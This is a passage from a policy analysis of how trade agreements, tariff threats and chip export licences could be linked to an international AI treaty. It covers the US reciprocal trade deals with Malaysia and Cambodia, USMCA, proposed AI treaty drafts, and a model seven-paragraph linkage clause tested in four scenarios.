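Lovely and Wan of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compared all nine agreements in an analysis that Dhaka Courier republished. Most partners agree to restrict dealings with companies on American sanctions lists, screen foreign investment and copy American import restrictions on third countries. None of the agreements mentions China, but Lovely and Wan think it is the obvious target. Taiwan accepted the most demanding terms on technology. It must restrict research cooperation with "countries of concern"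 and align with the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

Some of the agreements also penalise a partner for signing certain treaties with other countries. They are relevant to an AI treaty because they tie trade benefits to a state's choice of treaties. Argentina and El Salvador seem to have avoided such a clause.

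### The Malaysian and Cambodian texts

Malaysia and Cambodia both signed their agreements in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, but Cambodia obtained easier terms. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and stop its companies from undermining them. It is unclear whether this includes later US controls. If it does, Malaysia has promised to follow rules it has not seen, which the Mercosur states refused to do for the Paris Agreement.

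In Cambodia's agreement, the same article requires Cambodia to align only with relevant controls, case by case, when the United States requests it (World Trade Institute, *Cambodia*). To protect its "sovereign interests", Cambodia may also limit how far it copies American import restrictions. Malaysia has no such reservation, though it can negotiate a timetable.

Article 5.3 of the US agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia covers new trade deals with other countries. If Malaysia signs one that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations don't resolve American concerns, the United States may end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff of 24%, up from 19% under the agreement. The Cambodian version lets the United States alone judge whether a deal jeopardizes its interests, but doesn't mention restoring a tariff.

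Either side can also end these agreements without giving a reason, with 180 days' notice for the Malaysian agreement and six months' for the Cambodian one. The clause on other trade deals therefore gives the United States no new power to leave the Cambodian agreement and works mainly as a warning. In the Malaysian agreement, the clause adds a named penalty and may let the United States act without waiting 180 days, since it doesn't mention the notice period.

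The partners get little protection in return. Article 7.4 of the Malaysian agreement allows either side to impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security or to remedy unfair trade practices. Malaysia could therefore keep every promise and still face a higher tariff. If one side thinks the other has broken the agreement, it may respond under its domestic law after consultations "when practicable", and there is no tribunal to hear the dispute. The United States also has discretion over whether to reward Malaysia for following American export controls, because it "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers them.

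### Article 32.10 of the USMCA

The clause on other trade deals has a precedent in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. Article 32.10 covers free trade agreements with a "non-market country", which in practice means China. The term applies to a country that at least one of the three members treated as a non-market economy in its anti-dumping or similar laws when they signed the USMCA, and with which none of them had a free trade agreement.

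A member that wants such an agreement must tell the other two at least three months before negotiations begin and show them the full text at least 30 days before signing. If it goes ahead, the others may end the USMCA on six months' notice and replace it with an agreement between themselves on largely the same terms.

| | Malaysia | Cambodia | USMCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which new agreement triggers the clause? | A preferential trade deal that jeopardises essential US interests | A preferential trade deal that undermines this one or threatens US security | A free trade agreement with a non-market country |
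| Who judges the harm? | The text doesn't state this, but the United States acts if consultations fail | The United States | Nobody has to |
| Penalty | The United States may end the agreement and restore the 2025 tariff | The United States may end the agreement | The other two may continue without the third |
| Notice | Unclear | Six months | Six months |

Any USMCA member can already withdraw on six months' notice, so Article 32.10 also adds little legal power. Its advantage is that it provides in advance for the two remaining members to keep trading with each other, which limits the collapse to trade with the member that made the other deal. The EU–Mercosur agreement is meant to do the same when a state leaves the Paris Agreement, but would be harder to apply to a single country.

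Canada came close to testing the clause in January 2026. It agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut duties on Canadian canola. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that Canada respected its USMCA commitments and did not intend to pursue a free trade agreement with China. The clause may well have helped keep Canada's deal narrow, but it did not protect Canada from a tariff threat over a smaller deal that it didn't cover.

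### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Trump had used that law to impose the reciprocal tariffs. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *US Agreement with Cambodia to Enhance Certainty, Enforcement in Bilateral Trade*, the United States had promised Cambodia concessions only on tariffs under that law and left its ordinary tariffs unchanged.

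The ruling therefore removed both the benefit of the agreements and the penalty for losing them. The United States could no longer restore Malaysia's April 2025 tariff as Article 5.3 provides, because the order that set the tariff had lost its legal basis.

Trump replaced the lost tariffs with a temporary worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows this for 150 days. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* gives the rate as 10%. Trump also announced an increase to 15%, but *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that the ruling left India at 10%. The US Court of International Trade also struck down this tariff, but the government could keep collecting it during an appeal. While the tariff lasted, signing an agreement gave a country no advantage over one that had conceded nothing.

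The government then turned to Section 301 of the same act, which permits tariffs against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. In March, it opened investigations of 16 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and of 60 over goods made with forced labour. The second group included all nine countries with reciprocal trade agreements. In July, it imposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on the 60. Malaysia received the lower rate, which depends on promised forced-labour reforms, according to *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026).

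On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had harmful excess capacity. It proposed a further tariff on each, and a higher rate for most of them if it finds their commitments unsatisfactory. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* concludes that these proposals and the July tariffs effectively replace what the Court struck down.

| | Rate under the agreement | Rate announced in April 2025 | Proposed in November 2026 | If commitments are unsatisfactory |
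|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 19% | 24% | Up to 18% | Up to 25% |
| Cambodia | 19% | 49% | Up to 18% | Up to 25% |

In 2025, falling out with the United States could have raised the US tariff on Cambodian goods by up to 30 percentage points, but under the new proposal the increase would be only about seven. For Malaysia, the increase would be about seven points, up from five. American leverage has thus partly returned after nine months in which it was weak or missing, but the amounts differ from those the partners considered when they signed.

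The new tariffs are also legally vulnerable. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) reports that importers are challenging the July tariffs, partly because USTR made no separate findings for each country. The court heard the case on 30 September and had not ruled by late November. USTR issued 14 separate notices for the excess-capacity tariffs, each with its own findings, which may make those tariffs harder to challenge. None of the excess-capacity tariffs has taken effect. Comments are due by 5 January 2027, and a hearing will follow on 25 January.

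An AI agreement backed by tariffs could lose its penalty in the same way. Export controls on chips have a firmer basis in American law, because Congress expressly gave the president the power to impose them in 2018, and the February ruling did not affect them. A government considering leaving an AI agreement would have less reason to hope that a court would remove these controls.

### Malaysia calls its agreement void

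Malaysian critics had objected to the agreement from the start. RANE (2026) describes complaints that the government had rushed it and that its "poison pill" clause on other trade deals infringed the country's sovereignty. The Attorney-General's Chambers replied that Malaysia could end the agreement at any time by written notice, without American consent (The Star, *Malaysia can terminate trade agreement with US at any time, says AGC*, 2025).

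Malaysia had not ratified the agreement when the Supreme Court ruled, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said two days later in The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026). The agreement takes effect 60 days after both sides confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures, unless they agree on another date. On 15 March, Johari declared the agreement "null and void" and said it was "not on hold", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The government retracted the statement the next day and reaffirmed it on 17 March, CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports. CSIS noted that Malaysia would be the first country to walk away from a trade deal with the Trump administration.

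Neither government had sent a termination notice by then, and Malaysia did not need to, because a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it can decide not to become a party. Appleton suggests that partners whose agreements are in force might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances once the tariff pressure has gone. Courts rarely accept that argument, but it is stronger here than in most cases because tariff relief was the main benefit the partners received.

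By November, Malaysia wanted the tariff rate promised in an agreement it had called void. Johari argued that Malaysia had been the first to sign and that the United States had promised it a 19% tariff. He wants the total, including the 10% forced-labour tariff, to stay below that level, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. It is unclear whether the November proposal meets his demand. USTR describes its 18% tariff as "net of" existing Section 301 tariffs, but Crowell & Moring find no explanation of the calculation. The total would stay just below 19% if 18% is a ceiling, but would reach 28% if the 18% is added to the 10% tariff.

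The United States also relies on the agreement. Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods* reports that it may raise the proposed rate to 25% if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the reciprocal trade agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysian goods could thus face a higher tariff over commitments that never came into force. Geoffrey Williams, an economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*, thinks Malaysia weakened its position by retreating from the trade reforms after the ruling.

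Malaysia's most valuable technology exports are outside this dispute for now. The proposal exempts semiconductors already subject to a separate American tariff law, so a country can argue with the United States over the agreement without immediately endangering that part of its chip trade.

### Europe freezes its tariff cuts

In August 2025, the EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, but the European Parliament had to approve the necessary law. On 17 January 2026, Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, starting at 10% in February and rising to 25% in June. On 21 January, Parliament froze its work on the law.

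Trump withdrew the threat the same day, after talks with NATO's secretary general. Financial markets had fallen sharply and several governments were discussing retaliation, so the freeze was probably only a small part of the pressure on him. The freeze also did the EU little harm, because American exporters had not yet received the tariff cuts.

Parliament resumed its work in early February but stopped again after the Supreme Court's ruling, because it no longer knew what tariff EU goods would face in return. The negotiating position it adopted in March said that the cuts would expire in March 2028 unless the EU renewed them, and that the EU could suspend them if the United States broke the deal. The threat over Greenland had made Parliament less willing to grant a permanent benefit.

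Under the November proposal, most European goods would still face a 15% tariff, the ceiling agreed in 2025. The United States could raise the tariff to 20% if it found Europe's performance unsatisfactory.

### Technology deals

The technology deals of the same period were looser. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a legally non-binding memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Under its terms, it was to become operative alongside "substantive progress" on a separate US-UK trade deal.

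In December, British and American newspapers reported that the United States had suspended the technology deal. American officials were frustrated with Britain's digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American companies, and with its food standards. The United States did not need to prove a breach or give notice. The suspension stopped government cooperation but did not directly affect the roughly £31 billion of investment in Britain that American technology companies had announced, because that money was never part of the memorandum. Britain stayed calm and kept negotiating, which suggests the penalty was credible but small.

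Also in December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026 and India in February. The signatories say they intend to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology. The declaration creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for leaving. A country that left might lose invitations to joint projects, but the declaration doesn't guarantee any specific project that it would lose.

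The conditions on chip sales to the Gulf states are much firmer. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a plan for a very large AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE committed to align its security rules with American ones. In November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements.

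| | What is binding | What the United States can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal | Nothing | Government cooperation, at any time |
| Pax Silica | Nothing | Invitations to joint projects |
| Gulf chip sales | The conditions of each export licence | Chips not yet delivered, by suspending or revoking the licence |

The Gulf companies had started to comply before they received these chips. Under American pressure, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024. The EU likewise had the most influence over Vietnam and Brazil before it delivered the benefits it had offered. The United States can keep some of its influence after the first delivery because it approves chips in batches, and a buyer with a finished data centre has a great deal to lose if the next batch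 is withheld.

These licences bind the companies that sell and receive the chips, but they do not oblige the United States to approve the next batch. A buyer that meets every condition may still not receive it.

### Promises that partners discount

A partner that expects new demands will value a promised benefit less, which weakens the threat to remove it. In the first worked example on linkage, country B's trade agreement with A brings it 5 a year, worth 20 today. Suppose B now believes that each year there is a 25% chance that A will end the benefit for good, whatever B does. The agreement is then worth only 7.5 to B. Future AI cooperation is worth another 8, so B would lose 15.5 by defecting from both agreements. It would gain 18, so it would defect.

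The discount also affects lawful withdrawal. If A can suspend trade before B cheats on the trade agreement, B originally stayed in the AI agreement unless the gain from leaving exceeded 28. Now that the trade benefit is less reliable, B leaves once the gain exceeds 15.5. A has weakened its own threat by almost half, although the text of both agreements is the same.

Partners had good reasons to expect new demands in 2026. Malaysia negotiated with the United States over tariffs, forced labour and export controls in 2025, and a year later it faced an American review of its excess capacity, environmental policy and subsidies. Japan had promised US$550 billion of investment in return for a 15% ceiling on tariffs, and the United States now reserves the right to charge 20% if the money comes too slowly. The Japanese government called the November proposal "regrettable" but has kept to the deal.

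South Korea promised US$350 billion but did not confirm its first project until September 2026, after Trump had complained about the delay. It is still hesitating over a gas pipeline. Its government says it is unsure the projects will be profitable, so mistrust of American promises may not be the reason for the delays. India agreed to the framework of a trade deal in February 2026, shortly before the ruling cut the US tariff on Indian goods to 10%, and had not concluded the final agreement by late November. The United States is now proposing a 25% tariff, which would fall to 17% if India signs.

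These governments have slowed or asked for guarantees, but none has given up on the American market. The market is so large that even a doubtful benefit gives the United States some influence. The United States is more careful with China, which can restrict supplies of minerals American industry needs. Their trade truce limits American tariff increases to 20 percentage points, and the November proposal for China stops at that limit.

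Appleton cites the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, as an example of what can happen when US pressure disappears. The United States left in January 2017, before the agreement took effect. The other eleven countries went ahead without it, keeping the parts they valued for their own sake and suspending 22 provisions, almost all of which the United States had wanted. A state that limits its AI development only to keep its access to American chips would have a similar reason to drop the limits once it could buy chips elsewhere.

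## Proposals for AI, and how a linking clause could be written

Researchers who draft AI treaties have mostly proposed penalties that involve AI itself. They would deny chips to a state that leaves, make it give up the chips it has or, as a last resort, let other states destroy those chips. Some would also restrict trade in AI products. Few consider tying the treaty to an existing trade or defence agreement, so anyone drafting such a link would have to borrow most of it from other fields.

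### Giving up the chips

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Some models trained by 2025 already exceeded that limit. Members would also keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a facility open to inspectors.

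Only members could own or run AI chips on that scale, which would give states a reason to join. Scher and colleagues compare this arrangement with nuclear safeguards, which a state accepts in return for access to nuclear material.

Under Article XV of the draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, as under the NPT, cite extraordinary events. During that year it must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place approved by the treaty's governing council, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the exit clauses they found in older treaties. It also means that a state that gives notice but keeps its chips breaks the treaty while it is still a member, so its partners can respond to a breach and not only to a lawful exit.

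Under Article XI, the council can respond to violations by ordering extra monitoring, making a member give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions. Article XII goes further and applies to non-members too. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence or is about to start, any member may sabotage the project, seize the chips or attack the data centre. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

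None of these three articles makes another treaty depend on membership of the AI treaty. The trade restrictions in Article XII are a response to dangerous AI work, not to withdrawal. A state that left the treaty, gave up its chips and did no such work would lose its AI industry but keep its trade agreements.

These rules would be hardest to enforce against the strongest members. The council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself. It is also difficult to imagine the United States shipping its data centres' chips abroad if it decided to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

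They mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could build key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Or manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing the chips' licences. Renewable licences would work much like Switzerland's access to EU research programmes.

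Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would divide these rules among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons. Drafters would then have to link the AI agreements to one another, especially so that inspections continue when a state leaves the treaty that contains the limits. Most nuclear safeguards, by contrast, lapse when a state leaves the NPT.

### Restricting trade in AI products

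*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and others, 2023) proposed a trade penalty. According to the description in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a new international organisation would check whether each state enforces common AI standards and certify those that do. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

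This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, and it makes the threat easier to believe because A would have a selfish reason to carry it out. If B stopped enforcing the standards and lost its certificate, A would have to restrict AI trade with B or risk losing its own certificate and its access to every other certified market. Scholefield and colleagues think the plan could be a powerful incentive if leading AI states such as the United States and China adopted it. If either stayed out, B could trade with that country instead.

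Scholefield and colleagues support trade incentives by citing research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. This is only indirect evidence for linkage. Trade treaties may work well because governments want the trade, and in that case their success doesn't show that a trade penalty would make a treaty about something else work.

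The review also covers incentives such as joint research and shared AI resources. Claire Dennis and others suggest that sharing could appeal to the leading states too, because it might increase their share of the world market. If so, they would lose customers by cutting off a state that left the treaty.

Under the proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*, middle powers could set standards for imported AI agents. These standards would apply to the product, so B's companies could keep selling compliant agents after B had left the treaty. To discourage withdrawal, the importing countries would also have to make market access depend on B's membership, which carries more risk under WTO law.

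Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, consider a global AI treaty "improbable, if not impossible" and would instead write AI rules directly into trade agreements. They count only 18 trade agreements so far that provide for AI to some extent, mostly through promises to cooperate. They don't propose making trade depend on membership of an AI treaty, but they suggest a joint committee that could update an annex of technical definitions. A linking clause would need something similar, because the AI limits it refers to would change.

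### Whether the great powers need an outside penalty

Finke expects reputation to be the main restraint on the great powers. He adds that it matters most if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain. The same uncertainty affects trade penalties, because a government that expects AI to let it make most of what it now imports has less to fear from losing its reputation or its trade.

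Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful, because they think a shared fear of racing could make strong enforcement unnecessary. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The winner might also lose control of a system able to defeat the armies of great powers. Even if it kept control, the few people controlling the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

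On this view, both powers are better off if neither builds superintelligence, and each wants to build it only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

Suppose B thinks the chance that A will hold back is p. B does better by holding back if:

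10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. B therefore needs only slight confidence in A, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect. They suggest that the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough".

The result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, B needs to be more than 50% confident that A will hold back. If it is 12, B prefers to race however much it trusts A. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the dangers keep the payoff low. But they take their two assumptions from the advocates of racing and don't defend them, so their argument may not persuade a government that sees advanced AI mainly as a commercial opportunity.

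A trade penalty could matter for such a government. Suppose B would gain 12 by racing alone, but would then lose trade worth 3. Its payoff falls to 9, so it will hold back if it is reasonably confident that A will too. Without the penalty, that confidence would not be enough. Where a government believes its survival is at stake, Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change its choice, and a trade agreement could not.

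### A model clause for a trade agreement

Suppose countries A and B have a trade agreement that covers advanced chips, rented computing power and ordinary goods. Both also belong to an AI agreement with a limit on training runs, an inspectorate and the four-month notice period that Finke recommends. The seven paragraphs below would link the two agreements and bind both countries equally.

> 1. Each Party shall remain a party to the AI Agreement, accept its inspections and respect its limits. Withdrawal from the AI Agreement is a ground for suspension under this article, even if that agreement permits withdrawal.

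The duty to remain a party comes from the EU–Mercosur agreement, and the duty to respect the limits follows the EU's agreement with the United Kingdom. Together they cover a state that leaves and one that stays but cheats. The paragraph mentions inspections separately because US nuclear law shows that suppliers care most about them. The second sentence prevents B from arguing that it can't be penalised for using a legal right.

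> 2. The depositary's record is sufficient proof of withdrawal. For any other ground, a panel of three experts shall establish the facts within 30 days. Each Party shall appoint one expert, and the AI Agreement's inspectorate shall appoint the third.

The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps a treaty's official text and receives notices under it, so nobody needs to investigate whether B has left. An alleged violation does need to be investigated. Under the Pressler Amendment, the president who wanted to keep sending aid to Pakistan also certified that Pakistan qualified for it. An independent panel, like the arbitral tribunal in the new EU–Swiss package, separates the question of whether a violation occurred from the politics of the penalty.

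> 3. The Parties shall open consultations within five days of a notice of withdrawal or a finding by the panel. Benefits shall continue until the withdrawal takes effect, or for 30 days after a finding. During that time, monthly deliveries of advanced chips shall not exceed the previous year's average.

The EU–UK agreement also allows 30 days for talks, and Scher and colleagues give an accused state five days to explain itself. Benefits continue during the notice period because a state may change its mind, as the United States did over the Universal Postal Union. Deliveries are capped because exporters in Cambodia rushed to ship goods before EU tariffs returned. Without a cap, B could use its four months' notice to buy several years' worth of chips.

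> 4. When a withdrawal takes effect, the other Party shall stop supplying advanced chips, computing power for large training runs and places in joint AI research. Six months later, it may restore ordinary tariffs on up to one fifth of the departing Party's exports. If a Party remains in the AI Agreement but has not ended a violation after 30 days, the other Party shall stop only the supply of advanced chips. The members of the AI Agreement may exempt a state that inspectors find within the limits.

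The AI benefits stop automatically, as the Swiss agreements would after a notice of termination, so B can't rely on A's exporters to prevent the cutoff. The tariffs are optional because they would also hurt A and would do little to slow B's AI development. The one-fifth figure is roughly the share of Cambodia's exports to the EU that lost tariff preferences. Restoring ordinary tariffs carries little risk under WTO law. Stopping chip exports carries more, but the exemption for states that accept inspection, borrowed from the Montreal Protocol, would make that measure easier to defend.

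Most of the trade agreement stays in force whatever happens. By the break-even test, a narrow penalty like this is worth having even if it deters only a few exits.

> 5. No measure under this article shall affect food, medicines, medical equipment or the channel for reporting AI incidents. Inspectors shall keep their access to chips that either Party has already received from the other.

The EU–Swiss free movement agreement similarly lets people keep the rights they have already acquired if the agreement ends. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body may exempt medical AI from the training limits. The list of exceptions should be short and specific, because Russia used a loosely worded safety exception to supply nuclear fuel to India. The incident channel matters most after B has left, when A knows least about what B is building. Continued inspection is modelled on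 American nuclear agreements, which keep past supplies under safeguards after cooperation ends.

> 6. A suspension shall end 30 days after inspectors confirm that the state has rejoined the AI Agreement or ended its violation. The state must first declare every system it trained above the limit and keep those systems out of use until inspectors approve them.

Benefits return without a vote, so a minority of governments could not block their return, as a minority could under the EU's proposal for Israel. The Republic of the Congo reformed its diamond controls and regained its market within three years. The clause's second sentence is meant to stop B from leaving, training one very large system and then rejoining. It would be hard to enforce, since B could hide a copy of the system.

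> 7. The duty in paragraph 1 and any suspension shall end if the AI Agreement ends or expires. They shall carry over to a replacement only if both Parties join it. A Party's duty shall also end if the other Party leaves the AI Agreement. The duty shall lapse 90 days after the United States or China leaves, unless both Parties renew it. If the panel finds that the limits are obsolete and the members do not revise them within six months, a Party that leaves the AI Agreement shall keep its tariff preferences.

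An AI agreement could easily expire without any member withdrawing. Finke proposes a five-year term, after which the members could extend it by two years or let it end. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired after a ten-year term and one five-year extension. Paragraph 7 therefore follows the Swiss guillotine clause in letting the trade agreement continue after the AI agreement expires.

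The rule on the other party's exit addresses a problem with security guarantees, under which an ally could otherwise be punished for leaving an agreement that its protector had already left. The rule on obsolete limits is modeled partly on the 2008 nuclear agreement between the United States and India, which requires each side to consider whether a changed security environment led the other to act.

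### The clause in four situations

Suppose that many members of the AI agreement have put this clause in their trade agreements with one another.

| | Who loses what | Would the others act? | Which agreements survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state leaves | It loses new chips, rented computing power and joint research, and perhaps some tariff preferences | Probably | Both, but the AI agreement has one member fewer |
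| A member cheats but stays | It loses chip deliveries | Perhaps, after a delay | Both, unless the cheating spreads |
| The United States or China leaves | It loses little trade, and the others lose its limits on AI | Few would | Most trade agreements, but perhaps not the AI agreement |
| A member leaves because the rules are obsolete | It loses AI benefits unless it accepts inspection | Reluctantly | The trade agreements, and the AI agreement if members revise it |

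#### A small state leaves

B, which buys all its advanced chips abroad, gives notice of withdrawal on 1 March 2030. Until 1 July, it is still a member, keeps its benefits and can change its mind. On 1 July, A stops providing chips, rented computing power and places in joint research. From 1 January 2031, A may also restore some tariffs.

The tariffs would cost B little. If B sells A goods worth 20 billion a year and the ordinary tariff averages 3%, restoring tariffs on a fifth of those goods would add 120 million a year in duties. Losing access to new chips could delay B's data centres by years. B would keep the chips it already has, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would have to give those up too.

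A would probably act, because its chip makers would lose only a minor customer and the first step needs no new decision. The EU has also been most willing to penalise small partners. The main danger is that another supplier steps in, as France did when the United States stopped fuelling India's reactors. B's options would be limited if all the countries that make advanced chips had adopted the clause. The trade agreement would continue without a few of its benefits, and losing B would do little harm to the AI agreement unless foreign companies could then train systems above the limit there.

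#### A member cheats but stays

An employee reports that B has trained a system above the limit. B denies it, and A asks for a panel. The panel has 30 days to establish the facts, and B then has another 30 days to end the violation before A stops supplying the chips. A developer could finish a large training run in those two months.

The penalty for cheating has to be large enough to deter B but smaller than the penalty for leaving, or B would have nothing more to lose by withdrawing. North Korea was in that position after its partners stopped its oil. Suppose the larger system would be worth 8 to B, and B's linked benefits are worth 20 in total, of which chips make up 10. If B would lose the chips if caught, and expects a 60% chance of being caught, its expected loss from cheating is 6, so it cheats. The chips would have to be worth more than 13.3 to deter it. If they were worth 14 of the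 20, the expected loss would be 8.4, which is more than B would gain by cheating, and B would still have benefits worth 6 to lose if it left.

Governments would hesitate more than after an open withdrawal. Those with valuable trade at stake would question the evidence, and B's appointee to the panel might dissent. The trade agreement would survive either way. The AI agreement would suffer most if the panel confirmed the violation and A then restored supplies without B remedying it, because other members would learn that they could also violate the agreement and have their supplies restored.

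#### The United States or China leaves

Such a clause would not cover most US trade. The United States has no free trade agreement with China or the EU, and it would probably refuse to add this article to the agreements it does have. Even if South Korea had the clause and the right to withhold memory chips, it would be reluctant to use that right against the United States, which defends it. The EU did not add a climate condition to its pending trade deal when the United States left two climate treaties.

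If China left an AI agreement, other members could stop selling it advanced chips and the machines for making them. But the United States already restricts both, so China has less to lose. China can also hold back minerals that other countries' industries need. A supplier that wanted to keep China in the agreement would first have to restore some of the access it now denies, and China would have to believe the access would last.

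A great power's exit would therefore do its main harm outside trade. In Katzke and Futerman's model, once China believes that the United States is racing, its best response is to race too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The remaining members would have about seven months (the four months' notice and then another 90 days) to decide whether their own limits still made sense, so they might still be deciding when the race was largely over.

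Paragraph 7 would limit the damage to trade. If the strongest power abandoned the AI limits, A and B could let their link lapse and keep trading, whereas B would otherwise have to choose between obeying those limits and losing its chip supply from A. But small members could then leave without penalty just when their staying mattered most to the AI agreement. The paragraph also ends every suspension if the AI agreement collapses, so a power whose exit destroyed the agreement would escape the penalty for leaving. Keeping the penalty in force would be fairer, but A's exporters would soon question it because there would be no agreement left to protect.

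#### A member leaves because the rules are obsolete

Better training methods let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power required has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 3.7 × 10²² three years later, or one twenty-seventh as much. Developers could then comply with a limit set in 2030 and still build far more dangerous systems in 2033. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on such methods, but an agreement that only limits computing power would lack this protection.

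Experts also disagree about where the limit should start. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. B might leave because it thinks the limit has become too loose to protect anyone, or too strict now that safety research has improved.

Regularly revising the treaty's limit on computing power would remove much of the reason to leave the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would adjust the limit whenever developers reached a given level of performance with less computing power. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it.

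Fast revision is a problem for the trade clause because the council in that draft can amend the treaty without asking the other members. The United States and China could therefore change what B must do to keep its trade with A. Malaysia may have accepted a similarly open-ended duty when it promised to follow American export controls. A and B could instead let their own joint committee decide when a revised limit enters the trade agreement, using the kind of annex that Kushe and Mugdha suggest. But B could then veto a tighter limit and still keep its chips. A fairer compromise would be to apply each new limit after six months unless the panel upheld an objection.

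If the members fail to revise the limit and B leaves, A may be reluctant to punish it, especially if A shares the complaint. B would keep its tariff preferences but lose the AI benefits, though the other members could exempt it from that loss if it accepted inspection and stayed within the old limit. A state that left because it wanted stricter rules could easily meet those conditions, but one using the obsolete limit as an excuse for a larger training run could not, and would lose its chips.
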